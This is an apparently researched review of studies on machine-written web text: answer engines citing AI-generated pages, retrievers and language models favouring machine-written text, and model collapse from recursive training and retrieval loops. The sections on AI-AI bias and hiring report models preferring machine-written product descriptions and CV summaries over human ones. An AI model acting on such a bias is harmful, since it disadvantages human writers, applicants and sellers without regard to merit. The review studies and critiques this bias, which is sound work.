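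Visokay and colleagues report that machine-written text is about twice as common on long pages as on short ones, so length could explain some of the extra similarity. Dolezal and colleagues required at least 100 words of text, which should reduce this problem, but they didn't otherwise control for length.

Studies of narrower collections give conflicting results. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction. Vocabulary became more varied after language models arrived, with one measure up 18.9%, but papers also shared more four-word phrases. The study suggests that authors use the models unevenly and edit the output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that programmers' submissions had become more alike in syntax, but less so in meaning. Dolezal and colleagues found the reverse on the web, where text became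 more similar in meaning but showed no significant change in style.

The style test was crude, however. It compared which three-character sequences appeared in each pair of texts. Sequences such as "the" and "ing" appear in nearly all English writing, so two pages in very different styles can overlap a lot. The web-wide evidence that meaning has become less varied is suggestive at best, and the evidence that style has not become less varied is weaker.

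The link test is weak evidence of whether readers can trace a claim. It seems to have counted every link in the main part of a page, so a link to another product in the same shop would count as much as one to a government report. It also didn't check whether a linked page supported the claim. Readers also rarely learn that AI was involved. Russell and colleagues manually checked 200 flagged newspaper articles and found that only seven disclosed it.

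### What the public believes

Most Americans in the survey by Dolezal and colleagues agreed with all six beliefs, including the four for which the researchers found no significant evidence. Agreement was strongest on style. The published figures for false information add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong. If the shares who disagreed or were neutral are correct, 65% agreed, not the published 75%, which is still a clear majority.

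People who rarely used AI were more likely to agree with the beliefs. Excluding neutral answers, 88.3% of their responses agreed, compared with 76.2% of regular users' responses. Infrequent users may be judging AI by its reputation, but regular users may also be too forgiving of a tool they like.

Survey respondents reported whether they were encountering more false information, while the accuracy test used a sample of new websites. People mostly find pages through search engines, social media and friends rather than at random, and a few popular pages with false claims can reach more readers than thousands of accurate pages that hardly anyone visits. People could therefore be right that they see more false information than before, even if the average new website is as accurate as ever.

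## Audits and preference tests: whether machine readers choose machine-written text

Answer engines regularly cite machine-written pages, and language models often choose a machine-written description over a human-written one of the same thing. Researchers study this with audits, in which they send questions to a working answer engine and check the pages it cites, and preference tests, in which they give a model two texts and see which it chooses. Audits cover real products, but they can't easily show whether an engine favors machine-written pages or just happens to find them. Preference tests can isolate that preference, but most use old models and artificial choices.

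### What answer engines cite

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, taken from logs of what people had asked AI systems. The engines cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. Pangram's detector classified 16% of those as AI-generated.

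The true share of cited pages that are machine-written is probably higher than the measured 16%. The detector made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts, but it missed 31% of 105 recent articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated articles. If all 105 articles were machine-written and the detector missed machine-written cited pages at the same rate, the corrected share would be about 23% (0.16 ÷ 0.69).

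AI-generated pages made up 27.8% of Copilot's sources, 14.7% of Gemini's, 9.4% of Perplexity's and 7.3% of ChatGPT's. These percentages seem to be based on totals that include pages the researchers couldn't read, so the shares among readable pages would be higher. ChatGPT cited the most pages, about 15 per answer, so it cited almost as many AI-generated pages as Gemini (765 against 782) despite its lower percentage.

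The 25 most-cited sites, led by Wikipedia, received 23.8% of all citations but supplied only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages. Most of the other sites appeared only once or twice in the audit. An engine that cites many obscure sites may offer more variety, but it has less information for judging each one.

One of the larger suppliers of AI-generated pages was Factually, which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool". When an answer engine cites Factually, it uses another AI system's answer as evidence for its own. On most sites, a reader would have trouble noticing that a page is AI-generated. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the flagged pages for a statement about AI use and found none. They didn't check whether the pages were accurate.

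### Exposure and preference

The 16% share shows how often these engines expose readers to machine-written sources. It doesn't show that the engines prefer such sources, because that depends on the pool of pages they could have cited. With a known pool, the preference would be:

(machine-written pages cited ÷ human-written pages cited) ÷ (machine-written pages in pool ÷ human-written pages in pool)

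A result of 1 means no preference. Suppose 16 of every 100 cited pages are machine-written. If 10 of every 100 pages in the pool are machine-written, the result is (16 ÷ 84) ÷ (10 ÷ 90), or 1.7, so the engine cites machine-written pages at 1.7 times the rate of human-written ones. If 30 of every 100 are, the result is 0.44, or less than half the rate. Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't measure the pool, so their finding fits either case.

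The machine-written share of the whole web is a poor substitute for the share among the pages an engine considers, since it considers only pages that seem to match the question. Google's first page of results isn't the full set of those pages either. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches and found that nearly 30% of the domains cited in the AI summaries were missing from the first page. Citations also show only some of the pages an engine read. According to *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Perplexity's Sonar visits about ten relevant pages per question and cites three or four.

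The evidence is mixed on whether this separate selection improves the sources. Xu and colleagues found that the cited domains were more credible than the others on the first page. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and Reilly, 2026) found that, for medical questions, Google's summaries cited only 44.4% of the top five search results and leaned towards commercial health publishers. The cited pages scored lower than ordinary results on four of six credibility criteria. The studies used different questions and measures of credibility, so both may be right.

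In *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (2026), Kakimov, Tan and colleagues came closer to measuring a preference. They compared how often Google's AI Overviews cited AI-generated and human-written documents for searches on subjects where bad information can do serious harm. The Overviews cited AI-generated documents more often, even after the researchers controlled for search rank.

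However, most of the difference came from citations that were not among the search results the researchers had retrieved. For those citations, they again could not see which pages Google passed over. *10.4% of AI Overview Citations are AI-Generated*, by the detector company Originality.ai, appears to describe the same data. It covers 29,000 searches and classifies 7.7% of citations from the top 100 results as AI-generated, compared with 12.8% of citations from elsewhere. Google may prefer machine-written pages, or it may have drawn the second group from a pool that contained more of them. Originality.ai also used its own detector and has an interest in finding AI text.

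Even after controlling for search rank, the pages being compared can differ in other ways, and *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Its search agent, which ran on GPT-5.4, cited 85.1% of the documents that first appeared at the top of its search results and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place. The researchers then replayed the recorded searches with two documents swapped and had the model write the answer again. In these replays, a higher position raised a document's chance of being cited by only 7.9 percentage points, and it made no difference in a second set of searches. The swaps weren't all between first and fifth place, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but much of the original gap probably existed because better documents rank higher.

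Google could likewise cite machine-written pages more often because they are newer or answer the question more directly, rather than because a machine wrote them. Results for Google also may not hold for other engines. In data analysed by Pagadala (2026) in *User First Intelligence*, video and community sites received a median of 21% of citations in Google's AI answers, but less than 10% on ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini.

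### Two descriptions of the same thing

A preference test avoids the problem of the unknown pool by giving the model two options. In the best-known test, *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models then wrote their own versions. For each product, GPT-4 first reduced the human advertisement to a list of features, and a model wrote a new advertisement from the list. For each paper, the model wrote an abstract from the full text. For each film, it wrote a description from only the title and year.

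The same five models were then given the human and machine versions together and had to recommend one product, paper or film. Each pair appeared in both orders, because many models tend to choose whichever option comes first. Thirteen research assistants also chose between the versions without knowing which one a machine had written.

| Machine-written text | Author | Chosen by people | Chosen by models |
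|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Film summaries | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Product descriptions | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Film summaries | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The human judges serve as a control for quality. If GPT-4 writes better abstracts, people should prefer them too, and they did. Laurito and colleagues therefore count as bias only the amount by which models' preference for machine-written text exceeds people's. With GPT-4's text, this gap is 53 percentage points for products, 17 for papers and 12 for films. There is no gap for GPT-3.5's film summaries.

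This human baseline is weak because only about six people judged each kind of text, and they were paid assistants rather than shoppers. They could also answer that they had no preference, and those answers seem to count in the totals. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives the counts for GPT-3.5's product descriptions. People chose the machine's text 94 times, the human text 185 times and neither 42 times. Leaving out the undecided answers raises the machine's share from 29% to 34%, which is still far below the models' 66%.

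A larger limitation is that both advertisements described the same product, so the user lost nothing when the model chose the machine-written one. The earlier version's prompt told the model to choose even though the products might be practically identical. The test therefore shows which description a model prefers when it has little else to go on, but not whether a shopping agent would accept a worse product because a machine described it. Researchers could test this by raising the price of the product with the machine-written description until the agent stopped choosing it, much as Allouah and colleagues put a price on a product's position on the page.

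All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a direct repeat on the leading models of 2026. Newer models might have lost this preference or have a stronger one. The closest recent evidence covers only parts of the question, namely page layout and the effect of labels.

### Whether models prefer their own writing

"AI–AI bias" could mean that models like machine-written text in general or that each model likes its own. The 2024 version's subtitle, *Large Language Models Favor Their Own Generated Content*, suggests the second meaning. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested it by reanalysing 21,828 choices from the published study. Since the same five models wrote the texts and chose between them, the results form a table with five writers and five choosers for each kind of text. The premium for a model's own text is:

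average rate at which models chose their own text − average rate at which they chose other models' text

Because the table is complete, a model that writes well or favors all machine text raises both averages equally and doesn't affect the premium. For products, models chose their own descriptions over the human ones 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions 77.5% of the time, a premium of 1.3 percentage points. The premium was −1.0 points for papers and 5.4 for films. Across all three it was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

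To see whether chance could explain this, Żatuchin recalculated the premium for all 120 ways of matching choosers to writers. If models favoured their own text, the true matching should give a higher premium than nearly all the others, but 17 of the 120 matchings gave one at least as large (p = 0.14). The test had a 97% chance of detecting a true premium of five points, so a premium that large is unlikely for these models, but one of two or three points is quite possible.

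The data still support the main claim, as all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The data don't support the idea that a model recognises and prefers its own writing. For a seller, this means that one description written by a strong model should appeal to many buyers' agents. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI engines describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in the question, but the analysis uses public data that others can check.

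Models also don't seem to favour text because they believe a machine wrote it. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), AI judges of literary style chose the AI-written text 49.7% of the time when it had no label, 39.6% when it was correctly labelled, and 62.7% when it was falsely labelled as human-written. The effect of labels may depend on the text. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that Claude gave one text a higher score when the label named a rival model, while Gemini gave another text a lower score when the label named a rival.

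The unlabelled result also shows that models don't always prefer machine-written text. Models that strongly prefer machine-written advertisements may have no preference between machine-written and human-written fiction, though the studies used different models as well as different texts.

### Search systems that rank machine text higher

An answer engine can cite only the pages that its retrieval step finds. Many systems use a dense retriever, a model that ranks passages by how closely their embeddings (lists of numbers) match the question's. Several studies found that dense retrievers tend to rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, which researchers call source bias.

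Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced this result and showed that it depends on training. They used collections that paired each human-written passage with a rewrite by the model Llama 2. On a collection of scientific passages, the version of the retriever Contriever trained without human judgements of relevance ranked the right human-written passage first in 27.7% of searches and its machine-written counterpart first in 22.7%.

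A second version of Contriever had further training on MS MARCO, a large set of search questions paired with passages that people had marked as relevant. With the same passages, the preference reversed: this version put the machine-written twin first in 31.0% of searches and the human passage first in 24.0%.

Other training data could push the preference much further in either direction. After training on human-written passages from a collection of general questions, Contriever ranked the human passage first in 41.7% of searches on that collection and the twin first in 14.6%. After training on the rewritten passages, it ranked the human passage first in 22.1% and the twin first in 36.7%. Source bias therefore depends on the training data and is not inherent to dense retrievers, but many retrievers may well have it because MS MARCO is a standard training set.

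Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, which tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five retrievers that relied most on human relevance judgements favoured machine-written text on every collection, although a few of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The other eight gave mixed results. Making the machine-written passages longer than the human ones didn't change the direction of the bias.

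Huang and colleagues think that these retrievers learn to treat smooth writing as a sign of relevance. Suppose 80% of the passages that people marked as relevant are smoothly written, but only 50% of the others are. Smooth writing then helps a retriever guess which passages are relevant, so it learns in training to score smooth passages higher. Machine-written passages tend to be smooth, so they also score higher, even when they answer the question no better.

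The researchers tested this by changing the wrong answers used in training. Normally, many of these come from the whole collection. In one version, they used only passages that people had marked as relevant to some other question, so the right and wrong answers were about equally well written. As expected, the bias shrank. Machine text's share of the weight in the top five results, where higher positions count for more, fell from about 55% in the normal version to about 51% in the changed one. The retriever also became less accurate.

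A second method needs no retraining. It averages the difference between the embeddings of machine-written passages and those of their human-written counterparts, then removes that component from every passage's embedding. In five collections, this left between 10% and 67% of the original bias, depending on the retriever.

It is less clear which features of the writing form the shortcut. Predictability alone explains very little, though it was an earlier theory because language models write text that other models can easily predict. Xion and Nejdl found that retrievers scored the more predictable of two twins higher only about half the time, and sometimes less. Huang and colleagues did find a link between predictability and score, but the largest correlation was −0.033, which accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in scores.

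These experiments don't show how large the effect is on the real web. Every human-written passage had a machine-written competitor with the same meaning, which is rare outside a laboratory, and commercial search engines use many other signals. Xion and Nejdl warn of a feedback loop in which retrievers trained on a web full of machine text come to prefer it even more. Simulations of such loops, including one called retrieval collapse, belong with the evidence on what happens when AI output becomes AI input.

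A preference could also arise after retrieval, when a model writes an answer from the passages. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tested this by having two models transform the same retrieved documents. Which model wrote a version seemed to affect how well it worked, but this effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether the version still contained the answer. For example, if one model's summary of a page about a bridge keeps the opening year and the other's omits it, the first is more useful for finding the year, regardless of which model wrote it.

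### Job applications

Hiring is a more worrying case because an applicant may lose a job to someone with a better-worded CV. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) simulated employers that screen applicants with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or LLaMA-3.3-70B. Each round used five candidates and two versions of each CV, one with a summary written by a person and the other with a summary written by the screening model from the same content.

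Candidates whose CV summaries came from the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than those with human-written summaries, depending on the occupation. Without bias, each kind of CV should get two of every four interview places. With a 23% advantage, the machine-written versions would get about 2.2 places and the human-written ones 1.8. With a 60% advantage, they would get about 2.5 and 1.5.

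Despite the paper's title, this shortlisting test can't show that a model prefers its own text to other models' text. It compares the screening model's text with human text, so a general preference for machine-written text would produce the same result. If models share that general preference, any good model will help applicants, but if each favours its own text, applicants gain by finding out which model the employer uses, and the employer's choice of software partly decides who gets an interview.

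Keeping the content constant controls for the candidate's qualifications but not for how clearly each summary presents them, though the researchers say it effectively controls for quality. The shortlisting comparison also has no baseline from human recruiters. Shahidi and colleagues cited research in which help with writing raised applicants' chances of being hired, so people may also reward better-written applications. A screening model's preference would be a new problem only to the extent that it is stronger than theirs.

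### Machine style or clearer text

Some of these results arise because the machine-written text is clearer. People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts. A rewritten document helps an answer engine more if it keeps the answer. Żatuchin also cites work by Chen, Wei and colleagues in which models judged answers to questions with checkable solutions. Strong models often preferred their own answers, mostly because those answers were right.

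Formatting can affect how often a model cites a document. In another part of their experiment, Selvam and Ghosh had a model write two versions of a web document with the same facts, one in ordinary paragraphs and one with headings, short paragraphs and lists or a table. GPT-5.4 cited the structured version about 0.5 more times per answer, from an average of about 2.7. The results were too uncertain to show whether structure made GPT-5.4 more or less likely to cite the document at all. A model wrote both versions, so a preference for machine authorship can't explain the difference in citation counts, and a person could add headings just as easily.

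But clearer text can't explain everything. Contriever's preference between the same passages reversed after different training, so the cause must lie at least partly in the retriever. The models' choice of product descriptions is also hard to explain by quality, because people usually preferred the human versions. Models may respond to useful details that people miss, but a learned preference for a certain style seems more likely. Żatuchin cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which rewriting both answers in one style cut models' preference for their own answers by a third to a half, so style seems to account for a good part of that preference, but not all of it.

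The best explanation is that models respond to certain features of a text, whoever wrote it, and that these features are more common in machine-written text. Some of them, such as a clear layout or a complete answer, help readers, but others, such as smoothness, are poor evidence that a page is useful or true. Human writers can adopt the same features, and many will have a commercial reason to do so. This could make pages more alike even if people wrote them all.

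Most of these tests kept the facts the same in both texts, so they can't show whether the preference makes answers less accurate. The few studies that varied accuracy disagree. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* cites a 2025 study in which factual accuracy outweighed any preference for machine text, and a 2024 study in which models favoured machine-written passages even when these were wrong. The 2024 passages came from the same group of models that then read them. Żatuchin points out that a model's own passage repeats the answer the model would give anyway, so the models may have favoured the passages for matching their own answers rather than for their style. If so, the danger is greatest when a machine-written page contains a mistake that the model reading it would also have made.

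## Models and simulations: what happens when AI output becomes AI input

Models that learn only from earlier models' output get worse, but keeping the old data and continuing to add human text prevents most of the damage. A similar problem develops faster in answer engines, because their answers can become repetitive without any retraining. Both findings come from mathematics and simulations. Researchers can run a simulated feedback loop for many rounds from a known starting point, which nobody can do with the real web, but the results depend heavily on assumptions about how people publish and reuse text.

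AI output becomes AI input in two ways. In training, a new model learns from data that includes text written by earlier models. Over several generations, this can cause model collapse, a loss of accuracy or variety. In retrieval, an existing model uses machine-written pages to write an answer, and someone may then publish that answer as another page.

### How repeated fitting loses variety

The simplest example of model collapse uses a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that roughly describes men's heights. Its mean is the centre of the curve, and its variance measures how widely the values spread around the mean. Suppose a researcher measures the heights of *n* men and fits a curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes her data most probable. She then discards the old values, draws *n* new ones from the curve, fits another curve to them, and repeats.

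Each fitted variance tends to be slightly too small. The researcher doesn't know the true mean, so she measures the spread around her sample's own average, and a sample always lies closer to its own average than to any other point. If the true variance is σ², the sample average misses the true mean by an expected squared distance of σ²/*n*, and the fitted variance falls short by the same amount:

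expected fitted variance = σ² − σ²/*n* = σ² × (*n* − 1)/*n*

After *k* rounds, the expected variance is σ² × ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*k*. With *n* = 100 samples per round, each round removes on average 1% of the remaining variance, so about 37% of the original variance remains after 100 rounds. With a million samples per round, 100 rounds would remove only about 0.01%.

A standard correction multiplies each fitted variance by *n*/(*n* − 1), which stops the expected variance from shrinking. But *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance still goes to zero in practically every run. Suppose each round multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but one round of each multiplies the variance by 0.75. Over many rounds, the variance shrinks in most runs, while a few runs with very large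 variances keep the average up.

The time this takes grows in proportion to *n*, so collapse could be very slow with large datasets. For *n* = 100, Suresh and colleagues' formula guarantees that at least 95% of runs will have lost nine-tenths of their standard deviation (the square root of the variance) after about 2,100 rounds. The formula gives only an upper limit, so this could happen sooner.

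Rare items disappear much faster than common ones. Suresh and colleagues studied a model that records only how often each word occurs and generates a new text of the same length each round. By their formula, a word that appears once in the original has about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds. A word that appears ten times has about an 82% chance, and one that appears 100 times is almost certain to survive. A lost word can't return, because it is missing from the text used to train later models.

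### The study that made collapse famous

Shumailov and colleagues brought model collapse to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in Nature in 2024. In one experiment, they trained a small language model, OPT-125M, on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later version on text the previous one produced.

The damage in that experiment was smaller than the word "collapse" suggests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined the results in the study's 2023 version. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose at first, then fell and settled between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's level. Later models also produced some text that the first model would never have written.

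Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any rise in error, error that grows without limit, and the loss of rare cases. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse, but another team cited the same graph as evidence that the model had avoided collapse.

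Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the popular prediction that future models will become useless is wrong, but that losing rare cases is a real threat. They aren't neutral, since Schaeffer and co-author Sanmi Koyejo had also worked on the best-known reply to Shumailov.

### Keeping the old data

That reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024), points out that many early experiments deleted the old data each round. The researchers trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the old data or was added to it.

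When new stories replaced the old ones, error rose from round to round, and by the eighth round one model wrote phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the new stories were added to the old ones, error stayed level or fell. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows little about whether keeping the old stories preserves the variety of human writing.

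Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of the result for linear regression, in which a model learns how an output depends on *d* inputs. It starts with *T* examples whose outputs contain random noise with variance σ². In each round, the latest model produces *T* new outputs for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from them. The expected error after *k* rounds is:

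old data replaced: σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × *k*

old data kept: σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. With 10 inputs, 111 examples and a noise variance of 1, the first model's error is 0.1. After 100 rounds, the error is 10 if each round replaces the data, but only 0.16 if the data accumulate. Accumulating data keeps the error lower because the examples from round *k* make up only 1/*k* of the data accumulated by then, so their noise has 1/*k* of its normal effect on the model and 1/*k*² of its normal effect on the squared error.

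Keeping the old data doesn't remove all the harm. Even in the regression example, the error ends up 64% higher than the first model's. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes the same point, that a model trained on accumulated data can still be worse than one trained only on real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested an image generator on photographs of faces. Its error still rose slowly when the data accumulated, and its faces lost details such as glasses.

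Records suggest that companies keep old data. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, traced the published training sources of the Llama, GPT and Phi models and found that developers reused earlier data and added newer material from the web. There is less evidence for models released after 2023, because companies stopped publishing the details. Still, a company would have little reason to delete human text it already had, so the assumption behind the most alarming results, that old data is discarded, is unrealistic.

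### How much new human text is enough

Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original data but added no new human text. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a model that repeatedly fits a normal distribution to a growing pool of samples. Each new batch mixes real samples with ones drawn from the latest fitted curve, and the real ones aren't labeled. Turgeman and Tirer proved that the fitted curve still approaches the true one if any fixed share of each batch is real, even 1%.

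Progress can be extremely slow, however. If the synthetic share α is below half, error falls about as fast as it would with real data alone, in the sense that twice as much data roughly halves it. Above half, halving the squared error in the estimated mean requires multiplying the amount of data by:

2^(1 ÷ (2 × (1 − α)))

| Synthetic share of each batch | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
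| Below 50% | About 2 times as much |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | About a million billion times |

Between a third and a half of new English web pages show signs of machine writing, so the web may be close to the point where more machine text starts to slow learning. This comparison is loose, because a training set isn't a random sample of new pages and language is far more complicated than a bell curve. Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator in this way. The generator improved on its starting point with every mixture that included new real images, but when the synthetic share was high, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory doesn't predict.

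Other findings are less encouraging. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that adding a small, fixed share of real data isn't enough to prevent collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a result known as "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

These results are compatible with Turgeman and Tirer's because they rest on different assumptions about the source of the synthetic data. Suppose men's average height is 175 cm, but 1% of the data comes from a faulty generator whose average is 185 cm. The estimate will settle at 175.1 cm however much data the researcher collects. In Turgeman and Tirer's process, each new generator learns from a better pool than the last, so its error shrinks. The web probably combines both cases, because newer models make fewer mistakes but old machine-written pages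 can stay online uncorrected.

Filtering out machine-written text would help most when there is a lot of it. Turgeman and Tirer calculate that if a pool of a million samples were built from batches that were 90% to 95% synthetic, discarding every synthetic sample would improve the estimate as much as having about 1,000 times as much useful data.

Real detectors would achieve less. Suppose a detector catches 72.5% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, roughly the rates found for Open Pangram on English text. If half of the new pages are machine-written, filtering reduces their share to about 22%. If 90% are, the share falls only to about 71%. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), earlier studies of collapse offer no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection of text is contaminated.

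### When many models learn from each other

AI-generated text on the web comes from many models, and learning from another model can be useful. Vu and colleagues started with three copies of a small language model and trained each on a different set of questions, two on science and one on school mathematics. They then pooled the models' output and used it in 15 rounds of further training.

When half of the training data was pooled output, models improved on subjects outside their own. In one comparison, a model's prediction error on another model's subject fell from around 3 to around 2, about the same as the specialist's. But the models also became more alike. Vu and colleagues warn that this could spread a shared bias, which better average scores could hide.

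Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether having more models slows the decline. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models. After each round, they pooled the models' output, shuffled it and divided it equally among the models for the next one.

A single model did best at first because it had the most data, but its perplexity then rose quickly. Over ten rounds, the group of four models had the best average perplexity. The group of 16 started badly but improved. Mixing in 10% original text each round also helped, but made less difference than the number of models.

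This supports the idea that a variety of models protects against collapse, but the experiment may exaggerate the benefit. Each of the 16 models trained on only a sixteenth of the text per round, so it had less opportunity to improve or decline. The models also continued the original Wikipedia passages in every round, which kept human text in the process. Hodel and West used models thousands of times smaller than today's leading ones, although the single model declined more when they used a somewhat larger version.

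The sources of a model's training data may matter more than whether the data is synthetic. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyzes mathematical networks of models that learn from each other's output. In these networks, a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing if the other model learns only from stable sources. A model collapses if its training data traces back to an unstable source, even through several intermediate models.

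### Retrieval without retraining

An answer engine's sources can become mostly AI-generated even if its model never changes. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) simulated this for 1,000 search questions in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. The researchers work for NAVER, which runs South Korea's largest search engine.

For each question, the researchers collected ten web pages from Google's search results. They then told a small model, GPT-5-nano, to act as a search-marketing specialist and write 20 more pages by combining some of the originals and including important keywords. They added these pages one at a time, raising the synthetic share of the pool from zero to 67%.

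At each stage, a ranking system chose ten pages for a model to base its answer on. One ranker was BM25, a standard formula that scores pages by how well their words match the question and gives rare words more weight. The other was GPT-5-nano itself. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, compared the final answers with reference answers.

| Synthetic share of pool | Synthetic share of top ten, BM25 | Synthetic share of top ten, GPT-5-nano | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, GPT-5-nano |
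|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

Both rankers therefore favoured the synthetic pages. In the final stage, BM25 put about 40% of the synthetic pages in its top ten, compared with 19% of the originals. The answers were still about as accurate as before.

The synthetic pages were better sources for these questions, which helps explain why accuracy stayed stable. By the judge's count, 66.8% of them contained the correct answer, compared with 51.7% of the originals. They combined information from several top search results, so a good ranker would tend to place them higher.

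Yu and colleagues describe the result as a collapse in source diversity, but they measured the share of synthetic pages, not the number of different facts or views in them. The loss of traceability is clearer, because ten synthetic pages could all repeat a claim from one original, as in the earlier example of the museum's opening hours.

In a second test, the researchers added misleading pages. GPT-5-nano wrote clickbait without using the originals, then replaced names and numbers with plausible but false ones. These pages took up 24% of BM25's top ten when they made up half of the pool, and 19% when they made up 67%. They took up less than 0.1% of GPT-5-nano's top ten. When BM25 did the ranking, they still received only 0.5% of the citations in the final answers.

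GPT-5-nano may not have recognised the false facts. The misleading pages may have been less relevant, because unlike the first test's synthetic pages, they weren't based on pages that Google had already chosen for the question. A harder test would change one important fact in an otherwise excellent page. The 19% also overstates the amount of false information, since 38% of the misleading pages still contained the correct answer.

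In this second test, accuracy with BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to the misleading pages, but it may be due to chance. Accuracy with GPT-5-nano as the ranker also fell by almost two points at one stage, when misleading pages made up only 0.02% of the top ten.

### Answer engines that read their own answers

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, studied a narrower loop, in which a model retrieves articles based on its own earlier answers. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means answering from retrieved documents. In 1,216 of 1,528 simulated runs (79.6%), the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time.

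A run starts with a question such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" and the pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews cited for it. The model reads the pages and answers the question ten times. It then expands one or more of these answers into online articles, which become part of its sources for the next round.

In the Twitch example, some streamers were initially in all ten of GPT-5.2's answers and others in only two. After five rounds, each streamer was in either every answer or none. xQc, who was in half of the original answers, was now in every answer, while Ninja, who was often mentioned at first, was in none. When the researchers repeated the simulation, different streamers remained.

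They tested three versions of the loop. For questions that ask for a list, a run counted as collapsed if all ten answers listed the same items. For other questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, a run counted as collapsed if GPT-5.2 judged that every sampled pair of answers had the same meaning. The results below are for a version of GPT-5.2 used in ChatGPT, on 101 list questions and 57 others.

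| What happens each round | List questions collapsed at the end | Other questions collapsed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| New articles replace all the sources | 88.1% | 91.2% |
| One new article replaces one source | 88.1% | 94.7% |
| One new article joins a pool that the system searches | 77.2% | 75.4% |

The list questions show the change more clearly because only 2% to 3% of them met this definition at the start, compared with 21% to 32% of the others. The search version is the most realistic, because new articles compete with the original pages. About two-thirds of all runs used this version, and roughly 75% of those collapsed. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also collapsed in most runs of the one-at-a-time version.

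A single new article had a large effect. When it replaced one of the original sources, 22.8% of list questions collapsed, compared with 28.7% when new articles replaced every source. With no new articles, the answers showed only their normal variation.

The model cited 38.9% of the articles based on its own answers, compared with 9.4% of the original pages that a detector classified as AI-generated and 7.4% of the human-written ones. Druck and Smith adjusted for eight quality scores and found that being based on the model's own answer still raised an article's citation rate by 26 percentage points, while AI authorship alone made no difference.

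Druck and Smith interpret this as a preference for the model's own content, style or both. But an article written to answer the exact question should be more useful than a general page on the topic, and the quality scores may not fully capture that. Żatuchin also found little sign that models choosing between descriptions preferred their own writing to other models'. Druck and Smith could test their explanation by adding another model's answer to the same question. If the first model cited that answer as often as its own, self-preference couldn't be the cause.

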